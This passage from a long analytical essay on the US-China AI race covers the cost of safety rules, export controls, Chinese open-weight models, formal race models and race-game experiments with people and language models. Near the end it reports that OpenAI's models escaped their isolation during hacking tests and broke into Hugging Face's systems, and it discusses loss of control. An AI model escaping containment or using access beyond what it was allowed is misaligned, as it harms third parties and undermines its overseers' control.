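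Money may not be the right measure, since a rich company can hire more testers but can't shorten a wait that the law requires. A compulsory 30-day wait before each release would cut an eight-month lead in released models by about an eighth, though the company could continue its research during the wait, as under the voluntary review scheme.

The companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is harder to answer with Alexander's method, because he estimates the cost of only a few similar laws. In an extreme case, if all fifty states demanded separate tests and each added 1 per cent to the cost of training, the same formula would give a serious loss of two to four months. In practice, a developer could send most of the same test results to every state, and the laws Alexander examined overlap heavily. The patchwork is therefore a reason to have one national standard, but only a weak reason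 to have none.

State laws on how people use AI may be a bigger burden. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess its effects every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A company like OpenAI would hardly notice the cost, but a small business might decide not to use AI at all. So the companies' argument is reasonable for some state laws, but not for the safety rules they often use it against.

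Alexander also thinks safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. In the table above, the lead grows by four months if copying takes 12 months instead of eight, but it doesn't grow if the leader moves 20 per cent faster against a rival that copies. A safety rule that delayed developers by a week but made theft much harder would probably be worth it on competitive grounds alone.

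### Slowing the rival instead

Export controls directly target China's compute. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be 10, and if America also sold China advanced chips, it would be about 2. The following table converts these ratios into time in the same way as before.

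| Change | America's advantage in compute | Equivalent loss of time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | from 10 to 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| Safety rules add 20% | from 10 to 8.3 times | 1–2 months |
| Smuggling continues | from 31 to 10 times | 6–12 months |
| America also sells advanced chips | from 10 to about 2 times | 8–17 months |

The figures for smuggling and sales are probably too high for any single year, because they count only new chips and leave out each country's existing stock. Even if the figures are several times too high, the chips matter far more than the safety rules.

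The chip controls seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that getting the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long wanted tighter controls, but Chinese executives have no obvious reason to help its case.

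The controls have also failed to stop Chinese companies from using large amounts of American computing power. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. They could do this without smuggling because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Alexander adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

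In November 2026 the government tried to close the remote route. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and exporters need extra licences to sell chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where the risk of diversion is high (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The aim is to bring the rules for remote use into line with those for shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A few days earlier Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had come under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that Singaporean and American authorities have investigated for suspected chip diversion.

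Early signs suggest that the new restrictions will slow Chinese AI developers. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that's true, these constraints have slowed the company but also pushed it to build more efficient models.

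Nvidia and David Sacks opposed strict export controls. Sacks did so partly because he thought China would have less reason to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Alexander thinks this is naive, because China wants to be self-sufficient and would use American chips while it developed its own. Anthropic similarly notes that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls. The controls may still have helped those efforts, since a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia chips is a guaranteed customer for Huawei. But that effect would have to be large to outweigh the several years of extra compute China would get from buying American chips.

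Some critics add that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though this result depends on prices and is weak evidence about the cost of training. Alexander answers that Chinese models are no more efficient to train than American ones. He also asks why nobody recommends scarcity for American developers if it is so good for developers.

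Another argument is that too large an American lead would frighten China into a much bigger effort. Alexander finds this overcomplicated, but it deserves more weight than he gives it because China's response could depend heavily on what it fears from America. He is right, though, that anyone who wants a modest lead for this reason can't also reject safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink the lead.

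### Chinese models in American companies

Many American companies use Chinese models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of the practice. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. They also concluded that no American open-weight model could compete at that price and performance.

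IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies run the models themselves and have paid Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common such use is.

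The chairmen compare these models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove it. The chairmen warn that removing Chinese AI could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model that runs on an American company's own servers doesn't need to send anything to China, and the Chinese developer can't switch it off. The model could still contain weaknesses or biases that ordinary tests miss, which is one of the chairmen's main worries.

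They want America to build its own open-weight models, track where companies use Chinese ones, and punish illicit distillation. None of this requires developing frontier models faster. America already had the best models when Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese ones, and a model six months more advanced would not have changed the companies' minds if it cost much more or they couldn't adapt it.

### Whether adoption matters more

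Some analysts conclude that the frontier is the wrong place to compete. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that national power comes from using AI throughout the economy, and that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most factories, hospitals and banks. The paper draws on Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread. It notes that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and has DeepSeek's models in 260 hospitals.

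These examples don't prove that China is ahead. Many industrial robots have little to do with frontier AI, and a hospital can install a model that its doctors rarely use. Ding himself doubts that Chinese businesses will adopt AI faster than American ones. Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption, partly because it believes better models win more users, but the House investigation gives some reason to doubt that they do.

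Klaassen and McDonald think the West's main obstacle to adopting AI is distrust. In a 2025 survey, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in America. Klaassen and McDonald recommend independent testing, public oversight and help for workers who lose out, and argue that such safeguards speed up adoption by making people willing to use it. This is plausible for hospitals and schools, where one bad failure could put people off for years. But Chinese and American attitudes differ for many reasons, including decades of different economic experience, so it isn't clear how much trust would increase with better testing.

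If they are right about adoption, developing frontier models faster would do little to decide who leads, and so would justify little added risk. A government would do better to help small firms use existing models than to excuse large developers from testing new ones. It should also worry more about badly designed rules on the use of AI, such as Colorado's, than about rules on training it.

The main exception is superintelligence. Alexander points out that if American models became superintelligent while China's were still approaching that threshold, China's advantage in robots and drones might matter little. Someone who expects this within a few years has good reason to care about the frontier even if ordinary AI spreads slowly. They also have more reason to guard American models and chips, because a follower who can copy superintelligence after eight months will soon catch up.

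## Why racers spend less on safety

Competition may make developers careless, even though a developer whose AI caused a catastrophe would probably be among the victims. Rendall and colleagues think it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety than to build safe AGI, and that a race would draw time and money away from safety research. A racer may then have to choose between taking more risk to win and being safer but losing. Formal models show when a racer will take the risk, even if it fully understands the danger.

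### A leader and a close follower

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has an ability c at building AI and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

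A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − e)s. So the follower holds back as long as

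s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would cut its own safety to just under 0.2 and win, because it prefers even a one-in-five chance of success to losing. With enmity of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.75 and stay ahead, and the risk falls to 25 per cent. The follower doesn't overtake in either case, but the leader gives up some safety to prevent it from doing so.

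The model is deliberately crude. Each extra unit of safety always reduces speed by one unit, teams choose only once, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The danger doesn't depend on teams accepting an 80 per cent chance of disaster to avoid losing, which few companies or governments would really do. With enmity of 0.4, a follower thinks losing safely is 60 per cent as good as winning, which seems fairly reasonable. It would still accept a risk of just over 30 per cent to overtake a leader that insisted on complete safety.

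Enmity here corresponds to the gap between V_own and V_rival in the break-even sum, where a wider gap justified taking more risk. The belief that a rival's lead would be ruinous is the strongest justification for racing, but it also does the most to make a race unsafe. If both sides come to hold it, enmity rises from 0.4 to 1 and the race becomes almost three times as dangerous.

The model also supports one argument for leading. With enmity of 0.4, widening the lead, Δ, from 0.3 to 0.4 removes the danger. But Δ is the lead in ability before anyone takes precautions, so a team can't increase it by skipping them. A country might increase it with more compute or tighter export controls.

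### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's ability. The table applies their formulas to abilities between 0 and 2. In this range, a team that drops every precaution gains an advantage equal to half the difference in ability between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
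|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's ability is public, this is because the best two teams are likely to be closer in ability. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But when teams know only their own ability, extra competitors can make the race safer if ability matters enough, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

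In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a little, on average, by cutting some safety, whereas a team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut a lot. If this holds outside the model, published estimates of how many months China is behind may do some harm.

But that would be a weak reason for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies rivals that sometimes restrain themselves and finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder.

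### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that separates two reasons for developing AI too fast. The model covers three companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Gan fixes safety research at 5 per cent of compute, so the companies choose only how fast to develop.

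Going slower is safer in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. But each company also wants to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. And although a catastrophe at any company would destroy what all three have at stake, each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Gan calls this neglect of the others' losses the hazard externality.

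A racing company will wait another month only if the delay reduces the total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is how much they discount the future each month, κ is how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5. The first part of the formula is then 0.75 per cent and the second, which comes from the contest, is 7.5 per cent, for a total of about 8.3 per cent a month.

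If a common rule makes all three companies wait together, none of them gains or loses position, and their joint decision takes all their losses into account. The threshold is then r, or 0.25 per cent. A company in the race will therefore agree to wait a month only if the delay brings 33 times as much safety as would be needed under the common rule.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
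|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Without a common rule on speed, spending more on safety helps less than one might expect, because companies respond to the safer conditions by racing harder. If every company has to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety research, the chance of catastrophe is still 53.6 per cent without such a rule, compared with 4.1 per cent with one. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on pace, to have little effect on speed.

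One company acting alone doesn't achieve much either. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, and chose κ to produce that split. The model takes the 18-month race as given and calculates how much slower the companies would go under a common rule.

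The results also depend heavily on how dangerous a race is to begin with. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12 per cent, Gan's way of fitting the model fails, because companies would already go faster than he assumed, even without a prize, since they are impatient and neglect each other's losses. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although these are not for a full-speed takeoff.

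Some supporters of speed will object to the assumption that safety knowledge grows by the same amount each month, whether the AI is weak or strong. If researchers learn most from studying very capable systems, as Bostrom expects, slowing down early would achieve less. If safety knowledge didn't grow with time at all, even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down, because waiting would only prolong exposure to the danger.

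Gan's common rule is also based only on the companies' interests, not the public's. Including customers who would benefit from better AI sooner would make the best pace faster, and including people outside the industry who would suffer in a catastrophe would make it slower. So 69 months isn't a recommendation, but companies racing for a prize would probably go faster than the pace they would choose together.

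In the model, open source could unexpectedly slow companies down. If they all published their findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would move at the pace set by the common rule, much as in the earlier case of a rival that copies everything. Real releases, however, come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them.

### From companies to states

Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation. The race between America and China has fewer teams than the race among companies, which should make it safer, but the two governments probably mind losing more. These differences roughly cancel out in the earlier table. When everyone's ability is public, two teams with full enmity run a 42 per cent risk, and five teams with half as much enmity run a 45 per cent risk.

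Racers could neglect other people's losses even more when the racers are countries. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a government that counted only American lives would ignore 96 of every 100 people a global catastrophe could kill. It would still have a very strong reason to avoid killing its own citizens, but it might accept a small risk for a large national gain even if the rest of the world, which shares the risk, would not.

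A country can bind all its companies with one law, but nobody can impose a law on the American and Chinese governments. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation is much harder beyond a country's borders. They fear that officials might tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Gan's scenario gives an idea of how much a rule for American companies alone could help. In it, delaying AI's arrival by at most 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. America's lead is shorter than 12 months, so it could delay for some of that time, but not all of it, and stay ahead.

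Governments may also disagree about whose AI would be safer. If each trusts its own developers more, each can sincerely believe that getting there first is safer, and both will hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race like the one between America and China, describes a "Saviour's Trap" that arises when racers hold different beliefs about the danger. Evidence that one side is more careful, such as the poor results of some Chinese models in tests of their safeguards, supports that side's wish to lead. But it doesn't show how much caution that side can give up before it is no longer the more careful one.

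Enmity can also change, because it depends partly on what the winner will do for the losers. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every company pledges a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes, which reduces enmity from e to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d is how much worse the companies consider the donations than keeping the money, on a scale where 1 is as bad as disaster. Suppose that they pledge half. If d is 0, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and with a lead of 0.3 the risk of disaster falls from 70 to 40 per cent. If d is 0.4, the risk falls to 52 per cent.

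Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining an agreement to share the prize, especially when the race is dangerous, because they give up some of it but are more likely to survive to collect the rest. Such a promise is hard to trust, though, because a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to break it, and a victorious state certainly could be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes a similar promise to share the benefits of superintelligence with China, but he would make it only once America was clearly going to win. In this model, a promise improves safety by making the follower less desperate during the race. So if America means to share the benefits anyway, it should find a way to commit to this early, perhaps by sharing some of them now.

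### Race games with people and language models

Researchers can rarely watch a company decide how much safety to give up, so some use games to study the choice. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 points but could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

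In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 7 if it was 90 per cent. People in the 90 per cent group still often chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses they decided on afterwards, they found that when a player was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe as if the opponent had played Safe.

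The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but there is much stronger evidence that players copied an opponent's unsafe move, which fits the idea that each racer's safety cuts encourage the other's. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. In another version, the p-value was 0.113.

The experiment can't show that competition itself made people careless, because everyone had a rival and there was no comparison group playing alone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people often took more risk when the winner took everything or when they were unlikely to win, though the results varied with the details. In their own game, players who took risks endangered only themselves. Real AI developers also endanger other people, which might make them more reckless,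 but they have far more to lose than a few points.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. Adding players didn't consistently increase unsafe play, contrary to what the model of Armstrong and colleagues would usually predict.

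These models' choices don't show that some of them care more about safety, because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also depended on whether the letter P or the letter Q stood for Safe. The newer models may well understand the game better, but their choices alone don't prove it.

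### Shorter tests and rival clauses

Company behaviour is more relevant than games but harder to interpret. The shorter testing periods that Miles Brundage described fit the models, and The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI significantly shortened its safety reviews after GPT-4. Shorter tests aren't always worse, since companies have automated much of the work. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling severe risks, explains that the company wants automated tests partly because they suit a faster pace of release. A company without rivals could more easily delay a release until testing was finished.

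OpenAI's framework also contains one of the clauses Brundage noted, which let a company relax its safeguards if others do. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

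Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The conditions make it better than a simple promise to match competitors, since OpenAI can't use it to cut safety first or to fall below its rival's level. However, if a rival kept cutting, OpenAI could follow with cuts of its own.

The reasoning behind the clause also works better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so once such a model is available, a second may add little risk. Loss of control is different because each powerful system is another chance for it to happen, so a rival's recklessness is a poor reason to weaken safeguards against it.

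The clause may change. In May 2026 OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August the company had begun to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the framework to assess a new model in September.

### When a racer slows down

OpenAI had two reasons to reconsider its rules that summer. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models had escaped their isolation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. It also disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level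 of hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did slow down. Axios reports that it paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped much of its research on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 per cent extra compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to all its training, it would delay progress by roughly one to two months, using the previous section's conversion for safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

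A company that cared only about finishing first would not have done this, so the simplest race models are wrong about OpenAI, at least in some circumstances. But these circumstances were unusual, because OpenAI's AI models had just attacked another company and everyone could see it. A company would find it much harder to justify months of delay over a danger supported only by a researcher's argument, and loss of control might happen without a visible warning like this one.

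The Financial Times reported that in July, just before the pause, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Since then, OpenAI has asked for rules that would bind its competitors as well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In October the company called for collective action by AI companies and for government measures that "shift incentives". Gan's model would predict this from a company that wants to go slower, but not alone. Asking is easy, though, and the test will be whether OpenAI supports a specific law that would slow it down.

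### The race to the top

Competition can also improve safety. If customers, employees or regulators prefer careful developers, a company can gain by being careful, and its rivals may have to follow. Supporters call this a "race to the top".

A small change to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a reputation for safety wins back a fraction b of the speed that precautions cost, for instance by attracting customers and good researchers. The leader can then afford safety of

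s = min(1, Δ / ((1 − b) × e))

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 if safety work recovers half the progress given up for it. If it recovers 70 per cent, the leader becomes completely safe. So safety work doesn't have to recover all the lost progress to prevent a race to the bottom, although it has to recover much of it when rivals are close.

Companies do copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.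 If the assessors can publish bad results as well as good ones, rivals that refuse similar scrutiny may start to look as if they are hiding something.

Still, customers reward some kinds of safety much more than others. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, because a leak would hurt the bank. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of global catastrophe, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people and the bank couldn't easily check whether the risk had fallen. A business that picks a cheap Chinese model for customer support, as Airbnb did, may be choosing sensibly.

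The race to the top is therefore most likely to work where failures are visible and harm the people who choose the supplier. Governments could extend it by refusing to buy from developers that won't accept independent testing. Countries outside the contest could do the same, which would give people in Jakarta or Lagos some influence over how carefully American and Chinese companies work. They would have much less influence over a military AI programme, which doesn't need foreign customers and can keep its failures secret.

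## When rivals can slow down together

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, but if both leading countries slow down equally, the gap between them stays the same. In the break-even sum, q doesn't change, while c, the chance of catastrophe, can fall. The main drawback is that everyone waits longer for AI's benefits. By the earlier calculation from Bostrom's equations, a one-year joint delay would help people now alive if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.3 percentage points.

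Getting both sides to do it is harder. Each might cheat, or refuse to start because it expects the other to cheat.

### Enforcement or reassurance

A promise of restraint does little in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone can detect and punish cheating, because each side races whatever the other does. Reassurance may be enough in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

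Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, of the think tank RAND, start from a prisoner's dilemma and work out when it stops being one. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan summarises their result as showing that restraint becomes stable once the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first.

Suppose that two countries each get 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race, and that a country gets 2 if it holds back while the other races. A country that races alone adds 4 to its 10 by being first, but loses 3 to the added risk. It ends up with 11, so it breaks any agreement to hold back. If it loses 6 to the risk instead, it ends up with 8 and would rather keep the agreement. The greater risk makes mutual restraint possible but not certain, because a country that expects the other to race will still race to get 4 instead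 of 2.

The same government can therefore face either game, depending on how dangerous it thinks AI is and how much it thinks the winner gains. Aschenbrenner expects a small lead to be decisive, which fits his view that both sides would break an early treaty.

### When pacing pays

Pacing means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two companies would do this out of self-interest, without a government forcing them. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to America and China.

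Each company can choose any speed from a pause to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed and sets a safety line, the level of capability that people can handle without danger. If the more advanced company goes above the line, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's.

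Suppose that both companies are on the safety line. If they pace themselves, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and they face no danger. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but every year they face a hazard h, the rate at which disaster strikes. In the simplest version of the model, h is the same however far above the line they go. The hazard reduces the expected growth of their profits by h, so pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

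g(α − β) ≥ (α − β) − h

or, rearranged, when

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If safety research advances at half speed and racing together raises profits by 10 per cent a year, the threshold for the hazard is 5 per cent a year, because the hazard has to cancel out the extra 5 per cent of growth that racing would give the companies.

A company that slows down loses some of its own growth. It suffers less from its rival's growth only if the rival slows down too, so slowing down alone is less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing stops being an equilibrium only when h exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 20 per cent and β is 10 per cent, this second threshold is 10 per cent a year.

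| Yearly hazard above the safety line | What can last, starting from the line |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Only pacing |

At 7 per cent, both companies would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up loses only about 1.5 per cent of the value of its future profits, but that is enough to make it race. The companies can keep a joint slowdown going by each threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

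The top row is worrying because the companies would still race at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster over ten years. They count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared at all about the harm to everyone else. The thresholds also rise with the rewards of racing. If racing together raised profits by 30 per cent a year rather than 10, pacing together would not pay until the hazard reached 15 per cent.

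Faster safety research reduces the danger directly. It also means companies lose less by pacing themselves, because they don't have to slow down as much. If safety research moved at 80 per cent of full speed, the first threshold would fall from 5 to 2 per cent. This is one reason to doubt that safety research and slowdowns are alternatives.

All this assumes that the companies start on the safety line. If capabilities are already far above it, the companies lose more by pausing, because their existing models remain dangerous while safety research catches up. If capabilities are too far above the line, the companies prefer to keep racing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which makes it hard to be confident that today's companies are still on the line. An agreement to slow down may therefore become harder to reach the longer they wait.

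### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A company that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

The delay matters most when the case for pacing is weak. Continuing the example, with profits discounted at 15 per cent a year, their formula gives the longest delay at which joint pacing can survive:

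| Yearly hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.2% | 5 months |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 7% | 4.7 years |

A few months of secrecy wouldn't ruin an agreement between two companies that clearly gain from it, but could ruin one they only slightly prefer to racing. If profits, danger and impatience all grew four times as fast, each delay in the table would be a quarter as long.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as METR, watch research inside the companies. A company would then learn much sooner if its rival had sped up. However, more information can reduce safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues from the previous section, where a leader cuts safety if it knows its rival is close behind. The results differ because companies in that model choose their level of safety once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they can respond to each other. Publishing a ranking of who is ahead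 could therefore do harm, even if letting rivals check that nobody has sped up helps.

### When a moratorium suits both states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses takes every precaution. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest case, losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0, and both states lose C if the winner loses control.

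A state that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a loss of control has a C of 0. Armstrong and colleagues' model allowed nothing worse than that, but Roussel and colleagues let C rise well above 1, because extinction would be far worse for a country than coming second. Their formulas give the following thresholds. In the last row, one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time if both make the same choice.

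| Situation | Both pausing can last if C is at least | Only both pausing can last if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, a safe loss is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, capability is a weaker guide to who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state well ahead, loser gets nothing | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". Equal rivals, shown in the top row, are in a world of preemption when C is below 1.6, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a world of trust, where each will pause only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, they are in safe harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

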